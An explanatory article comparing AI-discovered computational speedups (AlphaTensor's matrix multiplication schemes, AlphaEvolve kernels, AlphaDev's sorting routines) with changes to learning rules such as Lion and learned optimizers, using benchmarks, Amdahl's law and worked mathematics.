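# Have AI-discovered algorithms changed how models learn, or only made computation faster? AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, AlphaEvolve, Lion and learned optimizers

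## What separates a faster computation from a better way of learning?

DeepMind's AI system AlphaTensor found new ways to multiply matrices, and its AlphaDev system found new sorting routines. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to edit programs and an automatic scorer to select which versions to keep. It has produced faster code for the chips that train Google's Gemini models. A program search at Google found Lion, a formula for adjusting a neural network's internal numbers during training. Another Google team trained VeLO, a small neural network that makes these adjustments itself.

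Faster code for multiplying matrices gives a developer the same model sooner. A new formula for adjusting the network might give a better model, the same model for less money, or neither. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what happens in a training run.

### Inside a training run

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in tables called matrices. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a simple function to the result. Each entry in the product of two $n\times n$ matrices is a sum of $n$ products, $C_{ij}=\sum_k A_{ik}B_{kj}$, so the schoolbook method needs $n^3$ multiplications. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a deep learning model as effectively "a bunch of matrix multiplications".

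Chip makers have designed hardware around matrix multiplication. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes Google's TPU as basically a core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. Such a chip's speed depends on how fast it does arithmetic, how fast it moves data and how much data it can hold.

A kernel is a program that runs one heavy operation on a chip. Two kernels can compute the same thing at different speeds, because one moves less data or leaves less of the chip idle. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system for scientific discovery that rewrote the kernel for one operation in AlphaFold, the protein-structure model. The new kernel ran in 1,114 microseconds on an Nvidia H100, about 4% less time than the 1,161 microseconds an earlier AI-found kernel took for the same operation.

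Training consists of steps built from such operations. In each step, the chip runs a batch of training examples forward through the network and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs were. This loss is the objective that training tries to minimize. For a language model, it measures how badly the network predicted the next piece of text. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if any one weight increased slightly. Finally, the optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights.

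### Gradient descent and Adam

The simplest optimizer is gradient descent. If $w_t$ is a weight at step $t$ and $g_t$ is its gradient, then

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\, g_t$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. If raising a weight would raise the loss, the weight goes down. The weakness is that one learning rate has to serve every weight, and gradients can differ in size by orders of magnitude across a network.

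Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, deals with this by keeping two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero and so come out too small at first. Adam corrects for that and then divides one by the square root of the other:

$$\hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\qquad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t},\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

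The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The division makes the first step almost exactly $\eta$ whether the weight's gradient was 0.001 or 10, because $\hat m_1=g_1$ and $\hat v_1=g_1^2$. Later, a weight whose gradient keeps pointing the same way still moves by about $\eta$ per step, while one whose gradient keeps flipping sign has an $m$ near zero and hardly moves. Adam has to store two extra numbers per weight. AdamW, the variant that has long been standard for language models, also subtracts $\eta\lambda w_t$ at each step, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

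*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) writes the update as $w_{t+1}=w_t-U(g_t)$. For gradient descent, $U$ multiplies the gradient by $\eta$. For Adam, it is the recipe above, including its memory. $U$ can also be a different formula, as in Lion, or a neural network, as in VeLO. The optimizer is one part of the learning rule, which is the whole procedure that turns data and errors into changes in the weights. The learning rule also includes the objective and the choice of which data to show the network and when.

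### What a discovery alters, and what effect it has

A discovery can alter an operation, leaving the learning rule alone, or it can alter the learning rule. Separately from that, it can have one of three useful effects:

- A computational speedup gives the same output as before, up to rounding, in less time or on less hardware.
- A training-efficiency gain reaches the same model quality with fewer steps, less data or less compute (the total amount of calculation).
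- A capability gain is a model quality that the older method, properly tuned, does not reach even with a larger budget.

People who run optimizer contests have had to distinguish quite precisely between a faster operation and a better learning rule. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that times how long a training method takes to bring a fixed set of networks to a target quality on fixed hardware. Entrants may change how the weights update, which data the network sees and the batch size, but they may not use faster GPU kernels, on the grounds that a faster kernel would help every entrant equally.

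The part of training that an algorithm changes usually indicates what effect it will have, but not always. Adam, averaging the weights over time and capping oversized gradients together took up 15% of AlphaFold's training time. *ScaleFold* (2024) merged Adam and the weight averaging into a single kernel, which sped up the computation but left the learning rule unchanged. A new learning rule can also have no useful effect. Dahl and colleagues point to a survey listing well over a hundred proposed training methods, and say that the vast majority of the field never uses any of them.

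"Model quality" here means performance on data the network did not train on. In one example from Dahl and colleagues, an image classifier reached a lower training loss with AdamW than with Nesterov momentum (gradient descent with a kind of inertia). But its test error was worse with AdamW, 4.1% against 3.8%, because it had fitted the training examples too closely.

### Four tests

The following tests sort discoveries into these categories. They are working definitions, and other people draw the lines elsewhere.

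1. *The output test.* Give the old and new versions of the altered part the same input. If the outputs agree up to rounding, the result is a computational speedup.
2. *The savings test.* Find out what shrinks: the time per step, the number of steps to a set target, or the data.
3. *The catch-up test.* Tune the older method as carefully as the new one and give it more budget. If it gets to the same quality, the new method has brought at most a training-efficiency gain. If it stalls below that quality, the gain is one of capability.
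4. *The scale test.* Measure the gain on models and datasets larger than the ones on which the method was selected.

The output test is the easy one to apply, as long as it compares the outputs of the operation rather than the weights of the finished models. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and over thousands of steps two training runs can drift to different weights.

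The savings test needs more care, because total training time is the number of steps times the time per step, and a method can improve one while worsening the other. Metz and colleagues warn that a bigger learned optimizer may need fewer steps but more computation for each. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ran 13 entries through the current AlgoPerf and scored them by steps and by seconds. One implementation of Muon, an optimizer that multiplies each gradient matrix by other matrices where Adam rescales one number at a time, did somewhat better by steps than by seconds. The comparison is rough, since an entry that ran out of time got no credit for its steps either. As an example of the trade-off, an optimizer that needs 1.3 times fewer steps but takes 10% more time per step makes training $1.3/1.1\approx1.18$ times faster.

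Which of two training methods is faster can depend on the target at which training counts as finished, because their loss curves can cross. Dahl and colleagues show two runs of the same image network that end at 24.0% and 24.4% error and swap the lead several times on the way. The choice of target can also change a whole ranking. In the 2026 AlgoPerf results, Muon came sixth, but it rose to first when Kasimbeg and colleagues made the targets 12% easier.

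Once a target is set, one number can summarise the saving. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the compute-equivalent gain $f(C)$, defined so that a run of the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches a run of the old method with compute $C$. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half the compute for the same result. The gain is a function of $C$ because it may differ between small and large runs.

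Most claimed improvements do poorly on the catch-up test. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals on language models, tuning each separately, and found that several earlier papers had used a badly tuned AdamW baseline. Changing only the baseline's learning rate made training up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million weights, a gain as large as the one claimed for many new optimizers. No rival trained more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Copying settings from one optimizer to another isn't a fair comparison either, because even similar optimizers work best with different values. The best weight decay (the $\lambda$ above) was around 0.6 for Lion and around 0.1 for AdamW.

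The AlgoPerf results of 2026 are consistent with this. The winner was Schedule-Free AdamW, a version of AdamW that needs no preset schedule for lowering the learning rate. The method that came second out of 13 was nominally newer, but its entrants had chosen settings that made it effectively plain AdamW, the old standard, very well tuned. The contest allowed one configuration for all nine tasks, so it rewards methods that work well without tuning for each task. It is weaker evidence of the best each method can do with such tuning.

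A small experiment by Dahl and colleagues shows how easily a weak baseline can mislead. A minor change to the image classifier mentioned above raised the test error with Nesterov momentum from 3.8% to 7.3%, while the error with AdamW hardly changed. Without further tuning, AdamW would have looked much better. Gradually raising the learning rate over the first 1,000 steps brought the error with Nesterov back to 3.8%.

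The catch-up test also involves giving the older method more budget, which requires a second kind of measurement. AlgoPerf fixes the quality and measures the time. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) also does the reverse, fixing the number of steps and comparing the quality at the end. Neither measurement alone establishes a capability gain. That requires repeatedly extending the older method's runs and seeing its quality level off below the newer method's.

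The scale test matters especially for AI-found methods, because a search has to score thousands of candidates, which is only practical on proxy tasks, small training problems that take little compute. Gains do shrink as models get larger. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, the best alternatives to AdamW were about 1.4 times faster than it on models with 0.1 billion weights but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion, which is still small by the standards of commercial models. The ranking also changed with the amount of training data. Muon led when the data was modest for the size of the model, but two other matrix-based optimizers, Kron and Soap, overtook it when there was eight times as much.

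Gains can also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced. This compares network architectures, not optimizers, but it is a clear measured case. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolated to the compute of large runs in 2017, the gap was about 77 times. In the same study, Adam's gain over plain gradient descent looked constant across scales, at less than 2 times. All of these models had fewer than 30 million weights, so the constancy is suggestive at best for larger ones.

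### Amdahl's law

For a computational speedup there is a simple formula for how much a faster part helps the whole. If the part takes a fraction $p$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, then

$$\text{total speedup}=\frac{1}{1-p+p/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. According to *FastFold* (2022), matrix products took only 14.7% of AlphaFold's training time on an Nvidia A100 chip. Normalisation and similar operations, for which the standard software was slow, took much more. If matrix products ran twice as fast, then $p=0.147$, $s=2$, and the total speedup would be $1/(0.853+0.0735)\approx1.08$. Even if they took no time, the speedup would be only $1/0.853\approx1.17$. AlphaFold is unusual in this respect, and the share is probably larger in a big language model, but the share of any single kernel can still be small. AlphaEvolve sped up one kernel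 by 23%, which, according to Google DeepMind (2025), cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That kernel must therefore have taken about 4 or 5% of the run, depending on how one reads "23%".

A learning rule that needs fewer steps is not subject to this limit, because it avoids all the work in each step it removes, including the matrix products. This is one practical reason to distinguish the two kinds of discovery.

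### The objection that savings buy capability

One objection is that the distinction is artificial, because developers usually spend the time or money a faster kernel saves on training a larger model or training for longer, which gives them a more capable model. Dahl and colleagues write at the start of their paper that more efficient training cuts costs directly or produces more accurate models indirectly.

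In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use a simple model in which a trained network's performance is $f(b)$, where $b$ is the compute budget. When efficiency improves, a smaller budget is enough to reach a given performance (the access effect), and a given budget yields higher performance (the performance effect). They add that narrow measures of performance, such as loss on test data, improve smoothly, while the ability to solve particular problems may appear abruptly, so a modest saving could in principle carry a developer over some threshold. The model seems to me to describe what AI companies do with their savings only in the aggregate sense that budgets have kept growing.

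Savings from faster computation can be spent on training a better model, but that doesn't settle whether the discovery was about learning. Suppose a faster kernel or a better optimizer gives a constant gain $k$. Then $f_{\text{new}}(b)=f_{\text{old}}(kb)$, where $f(b)$ is the performance reached with training budget $b$, so the old method can match the new one with $k$ times the budget. Buying $k$ times as many chips would have the same effect, as would a fall in chip prices. Pilz and colleagues' model treats cheaper hardware and better algorithms alike, as two factors in how much training a dollar buys, and a price cut is not a discovery about learning. A capability gain is a different claim, that no $k$, however large, would let the old method match the new one.

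More efficient training also doesn't always produce a more capable model. Pilz and colleagues mention classifiers of handwritten digits, which have been above 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more efficient training there only saves compute.

The reply is weaker in two cases. The first is when data is limited. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) describes the same access and performance effects for methods that need less data, but a developer who has used up all the suitable data cannot buy $k$ times more. A rule that learns more from the same examples may then reach a quality that the old rule can't reach in practice. The second is when the gain grows with scale, as it does for Transformers over LSTMs. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, an LSTM would eventually catch up with any given Transformer, but the compute required multiplies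 as the target gets stricter. By the definitions above, this is still a training-efficiency gain, though for anyone with a finite budget it is much the same as a capability gain.

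## Do AlphaTensor's matrix multiplication schemes speed up AI training?

Neural networks do so much matrix multiplication that it is an obvious place to look for a computational speedup. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) found that AlphaTensor's schemes multiplied very large matrices faster than standard software, with gains of 8.5% to 24% on an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017. But at least half of the gain at every size they tested comes from a method that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969. They also timed individual multiplications, not training runs.

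### Strassen's seven products

The ordinary method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with eight multiplications and four additions. Strassen needed only seven multiplications. In the notation of Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, with $a$ for the entries of the first matrix and $b$ for those of the second, they are

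$$\begin{aligned}
p_1&=a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & p_2&=(a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
p_3&=(a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & p_4&=(a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
p_5&=(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & p_6&=a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})\\
p_7&=(a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12}) & &
\end{aligned}$$

and the entries of the result are

$$c_{11}=p_5+p_4-p_2+p_6,\quad c_{12}=p_1+p_2,\quad c_{21}=p_3+p_6,\quad c_{22}=p_5+p_7+p_1-p_3.$$

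The entry $c_{12}$ should equal $a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}$. Expanding $p_1+p_2$ gives $a_{11}b_{12}-a_{11}b_{22}+a_{11}b_{22}+a_{12}b_{22}$, and the two middle terms cancel. The other three entries work out the same way.

Strassen's method saves one multiplication but uses 18 additions and subtractions where the ordinary method uses four. This makes it slower for single numbers, since a chip takes about as long to add as to multiply, but it saves operations when the entries are themselves large matrices. Two large matrices can each be cut into four square blocks, and Strassen's formulas still hold with blocks in place of numbers. Multiplying two blocks of side $m$ takes about $2m^3$ operations and adding them takes only $m^2$, so at $m=1{,}000$ one block multiplication takes as many operations as about 2,000 block additions.

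The formulas still hold after this substitution because the $a$ factor is always to the left of the $b$ factor. Matrices don't commute ($AB$ and $BA$ usually differ), so a scheme that relies on $ab=ba$ works for numbers but not for blocks. Shmuel Winograd's scheme for 4×4 matrices uses 48 multiplications but relies on $ab=ba$, so it doesn't count as beating Strassen.

### What recursion does with a saved multiplication

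Each of the seven block products is a matrix product, so the same trick applies again inside it. If $n=2^k$, then $k$ rounds of cutting lead down to single numbers and the total is $7^k=n^{\log_2 7}\approx n^{2.807}$ multiplications, against $n^3$. In general a scheme that multiplies $m\times m$ matrices with $R$ products gives an exponent of $\log_m R$. For 4×4 matrices:

- 64 products (the ordinary method) give an exponent of 3.
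- 49 products (Strassen's scheme used twice, $7\times7$) give 2.8074.
- 48 products give 2.7925.
- 47 products give 2.7773.

Using 48 products instead of 49 lowers the exponent by only about 0.015, but the saving compounds with each round of recursion. For matrices of side 4,096, or $4^6$, full recursion with 48 products takes 12% fewer multiplications than with 49, and with 47 it would take 22% fewer. Real programs stop after one or two rounds and use the ordinary method on the remaining blocks, so going from 49 to 48 saves them only about 2% of the multiplications per round.

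### Schemes as sums of simple tensors

AlphaTensor could search for schemes because each one corresponds to a way of splitting up a fixed three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor. For 2×2 matrices the table is 4×4×4, with one side for the four entries of $A$, one for those of $B$ and one for those of $C$. It has a 1 at position $(a_i,b_j,c_k)$ if $a_ib_j$ is one of the terms in $c_k$, and a 0 everywhere else. The table therefore has eight 1s, which correspond to the eight products in the ordinary method.

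One product in a Strassen-type scheme is a triple of vectors. The vector $u$ lists the coefficients of the $a$ entries, $v$ those of the $b$ entries, and $w$ which outputs receive the product and with what sign. For $p_1=a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22})$, in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, they are $u=(1,0,0,0)$, $v=(0,1,0,-1)$ and $w=(0,1,0,1)$. Multiplying the three out gives a simple table, a rank-one tensor, whose entry at $(i,j,k)$ is $u_iv_jw_k$. This one has a 1 at $(a_{11},b_{12},c_{12})$, where the target has one too, and three further entries that the target lacks. Other products have to cancel those. A scheme is correct exactly when the tables add up to the target:

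$$T=\sum_{r=1}^{R}u^{(r)}\otimes v^{(r)}\otimes w^{(r)}$$

The smallest possible $R$ is the tensor rank. Finding it is NP-hard and also difficult in practice. The rank is unknown for 3×3 matrices, where the best known scheme has 23 products. A scheme with $R$ products shows only that the rank is at most $R$.

### The game AlphaTensor plays

Fawzi and colleagues turned this search into a single-player game and adapted AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, to play it.

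1. The position is a table of numbers, at first the target $T$. For 4×4 matrices it measures 16×16×16 and contains 64 ones.
2. A move is a triple $(u,v,w)$ with whole-number entries from −2 to 2. The program subtracts the triple's table from the position. Most interesting sizes allow more than a trillion different moves, against hundreds in Go.
3. Every move costs one point. The game ends when only zeros remain, or after 125 moves, in which case the player also loses an estimate of how many more moves the leftover would have needed.

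When a game reaches zero, its moves add up to $T$, so they form a correct multiplication scheme. The number of moves is the number of multiplications the scheme uses.

A neural network proposes 32 promising moves from the current position and predicts how many points the player will lose in the rest of the game. A tree search then plays out several hundred continuations from these moves and picks the next one. The search uses the network's optimistic predictions instead of its average one because only the best game ever found matters. Finished games go back into the network's training data.

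A player starting with no training would almost never reach zero, so it would have little to learn from. Fawzi and colleagues therefore made synthetic examples. Taking a table apart is hard, but it is easy to build one from randomly chosen triples, which are then a known answer for that table. They made five million such pairs of tables and answers, and trained the network to imitate the answers while also learning from its own games. They also had the agent play in 100,000 randomly chosen changes of basis, which rewrite the target table without changing its rank.

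The supplement to the AlphaTensor paper reports 4×4 searches in ordinary arithmetic with parts of the system removed. Without the synthetic examples, the best scheme had 64 products, the same number as the schoolbook method. Without the agent's own games it had 60, and without the changes of basis 58. The full system found a scheme with 49. Training on many sizes at once also helped. In modulo 2 arithmetic, an agent trained on all sizes up to 5 found a 47-product scheme for 4×4, while the best scheme from an agent trained only on 4×4 had 49.

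AlphaTensor trained for a week on 64 TPU cores, with another 1,600 TPU processes playing the games. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023), which uses a general-purpose constraint solver for the same search, objects that the Nature paper doesn't estimate how long the trained agent must run to find a scheme. In *OpenTensor*, Sun and Li (2024) rebuilt the system, changed how it makes synthetic examples so that it trains faster, and report that it finds efficient schemes.

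### What it found

AlphaTensor's headline result, a 47-product scheme for 4×4 matrices, holds only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and $1+1=0$. Plus and minus are the same there, so unwanted terms cancel more easily. A network's weights are not bits, so this scheme is useless for training. Fawzi and colleagues tried to carry it over to ordinary arithmetic by turning each 1 into either +1 or −1, but a logic solver proved that no choice of signs works for any of their 47-product schemes. Some other 47-product scheme might still work. The sentence about the result in The Decoder's *Deepmind AlphaTensor record for matrix multiplication held for a good week* leaves out the restriction to modulo 2 and mentions only that AlphaTensor improved on Strassen's 49 steps with 47.

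In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor matched Strassen's 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices. It found more than 14,000 different 49-multiplication schemes that are not equivalent to applying Strassen's scheme twice, the only kind previously known. It set records for some rectangular products, such as 76 multiplications instead of 80 for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix. Combining its small schemes improved the best known counts for more than 70 larger sizes, up to 12×12.

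Other search methods soon overtook some of these records. One of them is the flip graph, from the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, which starts from any correct scheme and needs no neural network. If two products share a factor $u$, then

$$u\otimes v\otimes w+u\otimes v'\otimes w'=u\otimes(v+v')\otimes w+u\otimes v'\otimes(w'-w),$$

so replacing the left side by the right keeps the scheme correct. A program makes such swaps at random until two products happen to share two factors, at which point they merge into one. The table gives the number of multiplications in ordinary arithmetic, with the last two columns from Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*.

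| Product | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor, 2022 | Best before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 48 (complex) |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 64 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 98 | 98 | 93 | 93 |

### AlphaEvolve's 48 products

AlphaEvolve worked on the 4×4 case by rewriting a program that searches for schemes. Novikov and colleagues gave it a basic version that uses gradient descent, starting from random triples and adjusting their entries to shrink the gap between their sum and the target table. Each rewritten version was scored on the lowest number of products it reached and the share of random starts that got there. The scorer rounded every entry to a whole or half number before checking the sum, to rule out schemes that were only nearly right.

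The winning program came after 15 successive edits. They added random noise to the triples and gradients, a penalty that pulls entries towards whole and half numbers, another penalty against large values, and a step that occasionally replaces entries with random ones. One edit swapped Adam for AdamW. The program is a small training loop with a loss and an optimizer, so a language model changed a training procedure, but that procedure trains only a list of vectors for one algebra problem.

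The result is a scheme with 48 products whose coefficients include the imaginary unit $i$. It also works for matrices of real numbers, but not usefully. Multiplying a real block by $i$ and adding it to another produces a complex block, and multiplying two complex blocks takes at least three real products. A single round therefore takes up to $3\times48=144$ real block products, more than twice the 64 of the ordinary method. The factor of 3 applies only once in the recursion, so the scheme eventually needs fewer products than one with 49 per round, when $49^k$ exceeds $3\times48^k$. That takes 54 rounds, which means matrices of side $4^{54}$, or about $10^{32}$.

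Dumas and colleagues removed this obstacle within weeks. They found a change of basis, which turns one correct scheme into another with the same number of products, that moves AlphaEvolve's scheme into the rational numbers. The new version works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2. They also mention that a similar 48-product result was announced before AlphaEvolve's. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) add that this earlier scheme cannot be rewritten without complex numbers.

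A rational 48-product scheme uses fewer multiplications than Strassen's for real matrices, but whether it takes less total work depends on the additions. Strassen's scheme, applied recursively down to single entries, takes about $7n^{2.807}$ total operations. The 2026 paper gives about $8.19\,n^{2.7925}$ for the 2025 scheme. The two counts are equal near $n=38{,}000$, and below that Strassen's scheme takes less work. Dumas and colleagues have another version that lowers the constant to 7 by first converting the matrices to a different basis, but the same kind of conversion also speeds up Strassen's scheme.

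### Timings on real chips

AlphaTensor's measured speedups come from schemes that Fawzi and colleagues found by changing the reward, not from the schemes that set records for fewest multiplications. When a game produced a correct scheme, the system compiled it, ran it on the target chip (the V100 or Google's TPU v2) and gave extra points for a short run time. The test multiplied two matrices of side 8,192, each cut into a 4×4 grid of blocks of side 2,048, with the chip's ordinary software multiplying the blocks. The resulting schemes use 49 block multiplications, the same number as Strassen's algorithm applied twice, and even more additions. They run faster because the compiler can fuse those particular additions with neighbouring operations.

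The gains over the standard software, in percent, were as follows.

| Matrix side | V100: Strassen twice | V100: AlphaTensor | TPU v2: Strassen twice | TPU v2: AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 10.3 |
| 12,288 | 10.1 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 13.9 |
| 16,384 | 13.8 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| 20,480 | 21.3 | 23.9 | 8.4 | 13.9 |

Using 49 multiplications instead of 64 would make matrix multiplication 31% faster if multiplications were the only work. On a V100 GPU, with matrices of side 8,192, Strassen's scheme gave a 4.3% speedup and AlphaTensor's gave 8.5%. Additions and data movement cancel most of the theoretical gain. AlphaTensor's own contribution is its gain over Strassen's scheme, which on the V100 is about 4% at the smallest matrix size and 2% at the largest.

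The gains are also specific to the chip. The two schemes were only 2.8% and 4.4% faster than the standard software when each ran on the device it was not tuned for. The timings leave out the work of cutting the inputs into blocks and joining the results. Fawzi and colleagues justify this by saying that custom code could do both with almost no overhead. That is reasonable, but users won't see these speedups until someone writes that code.

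Before AlphaTensor, *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS* (2018) described hand-written code for this chip, the V100, in which one round of Strassen's method starts to save time at a matrix side length of 1,536 and two rounds at 7,680. AlphaTensor automated the tuning with no built-in knowledge of the hardware.

### Why training software mostly keeps the ordinary method

Memory traffic is probably the biggest reason. Multiplying two blocks the ordinary way performs many operations on each number loaded, while adding them performs only one operation for every two numbers read and one written. A V100 can do about 15.7 trillion 32-bit operations per second but move only about 225 billion 32-bit numbers to or from its memory, so it can do about 70 operations in the time it takes to move one number. On a naive estimate, Strassen's 18 additions on blocks of side $m$ move $54m^2$ numbers,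 which takes as long as $3{,}780m^2$ operations. They save one block multiplication, which is about $2m^3$ operations, so the method breaks even at $m\approx1{,}900$, or matrices of side 3,800. The 2018 code did better than this by a factor of about 2.5, so the estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

By the same estimate, the break-even size is larger on a newer chip. An Nvidia H100 does roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its memory moves about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers per second. That is almost 600 operations per number moved, which raises the break-even point to matrices of side about 30,000. Clever code would lower that too. But chip makers have increased arithmetic speed much faster than memory speed, partly by adding units that only do ordinary matrix multiplication, and this makes it less worthwhile to save multiplications by moving more data. Developers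 also split large models across many chips, so each chip multiplies smaller matrices.

Rounding is the other problem. Suppose $a_{11}=1$, $a_{12}=0$, $b_{12}=0.01$ and $b_{22}=1{,}000$, so $c_{12}$ should be 0.01. The ordinary method gets this right. Strassen's method first computes $b_{12}-b_{22}=-999.99$. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the nearest available number is −1,000. Then $p_1=-1{,}000$ and $p_2=1{,}000$, so $c_{12}=p_1+p_2$ comes out as 0. The 0.01 is lost because Strassen's method combines it directly with 1,000, which the ordinary method would first have multiplied by 0.

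The growth factor is the factor by which each round of a scheme can multiply the worst-case error. To calculate it, take each product that feeds into an output entry, multiply the sum of the absolute coefficients on its $a$ side by the same sum on its $b$ side, and add up the results. The growth factor is the largest total over all outputs. For Strassen's $c_{11}$ the total is $4+4+2+2=12$, against 2 for the ordinary 2×2 method. Over a 4×4 round, the ordinary method has a factor of 4, Strassen's used twice has 144, and AlphaTensor's 49-product schemes range from 136 to 1,046. The rational 48-product scheme of 2025 has 288. The 2026 variant lowers this to 148 but needs about a fifth more operations, with a constant of 9.875 instead of 8.19. Typical errors are much smaller than these worst cases, but the TPU timings above used bfloat16, which has little precision to spare, and Fawzi and colleagues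 measured speed without training a model.

### Has anyone trained a large model this way?

Fawzi and colleagues don't report training a model with AlphaTensor's schemes. Google DeepMind had the schemes, the chips and a reason to announce a success, but it credits AlphaEvolve's saving in Gemini's training to a rule for dividing large matrix products into tiles that fit in the chip's fast memory. This is weak evidence that the schemes don't speed up training, since companies don't publish every detail of their kernels.

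Outside opinions differ on the practical value. An article in Communications of the ACM, which quotes Fawzi, described the results as more theoretical than practical at that point. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* estimated the gain over Strassen's algorithm at about 4% and thought practical use was probably near. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls AlphaTensor's results "practically significant", based on the same hardware timings.

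Even if every matrix product in a training run became 8.5% faster, the V100 figure for matrices of side 8,192, the whole run would speed up only modestly. Amdahl's law gives a total speedup of 6.7% if matrix products take 80% of the run, and 1.2% if they take 14.7%, as in AlphaFold.

### The four tests

In exact arithmetic, a correct AlphaTensor scheme returns the same matrix as the ordinary method for every input. It can shorten the time for each product, but training still takes the same number of steps and the same amount of data. The ordinary method can reach the same result by running a little longer, so AlphaTensor's schemes are computational speedups, if they save time at all. The gains on Nvidia's V100 GPU grow with the size of the matrices, but a bigger model doesn't necessarily mean bigger products on each chip.

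These schemes could change what a network learns only through rounding error, which seems unlikely to help. Gradients are already noisy because each training step uses a random batch of examples, so a little extra rounding error would probably make no difference. In 16-bit formats, a scheme with a large growth factor might add enough error to matter, and the likely result would be a worse model or a failed run. Training the same network once with the scheme and once with standard multiplication, then comparing the losses, would show whether the error matters for a given scheme and number format.

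## What did AlphaDev's sorting routines change?

AlphaDev came eight months after AlphaTensor, and its results went into software that people use. Since 2022, libc++, the C++ standard library of the LLVM compiler project, has included its routines for sorting three, four and five numbers. They cut the time for these very short sorts by at least half, but for long sorts by only about 1%. Most of the gain on short sorts came from a programming style that human experts already knew.

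### Why libraries have special code for three numbers

A general sorting program such as quicksort splits an array by picking one number and moving smaller numbers to its left and larger ones to its right. It then splits each side the same way until the pieces are short. Splitting is an inefficient way to sort three numbers, so libraries use small dedicated routines for the shortest pieces. Sorting a quarter of a million numbers produces thousands of these pieces, so it calls the routines thousands of times.

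The fast way to write such a routine is as a fixed list of instructions with no branches, which are points where the program goes one of two ways depending on a comparison. Processors predict which way a branch will go and start working ahead. When a branch compares two random numbers, the prediction is wrong about half the time, and the processor throws away the work. Branch-free code avoids this by running the same instructions for every input. It relies on the conditional move, an instruction that copies a number from one register (a storage slot inside the processor) to another only if the last comparison came out a certain way.

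The standard way to sort a few numbers is with a sorting network, a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps that each put two numbers in order. Three numbers need three steps, four need five and five need nine. On Intel and AMD processors, each step takes four instructions: a copy into a spare register, a comparison and two conditional moves. Each number also needs one instruction to load it from memory and one to store it. That makes $3\times4+6=18$ instructions for three numbers, $5\times4+8=28$ for four and $9\times4+10=46$ for five. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) set out to beat these human benchmarks in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*.

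### The assembly game

AlphaDev writes a routine one instruction at a time, in a single-player game like AlphaTensor's.

1. The position is the program so far, together with the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on a set of test inputs.
2. A move adds one instruction to the end of the program. The rules exclude illegal or pointless moves, such as two comparisons in a row.
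3. The reward has a part for correctness, which depends on how the outputs compare with the sorted answers, and a part for speed. The speed part is either a penalty for each instruction or the measured running time.

AlphaDev's game ends after a limited number of moves. Testing every possible order of the inputs can prove a fixed-length routine correct, because the routine only compares inputs with each other, so its behaviour depends only on their order. Counting ties, there are 13 possible orders for three numbers, 75 for four and 541 for five.

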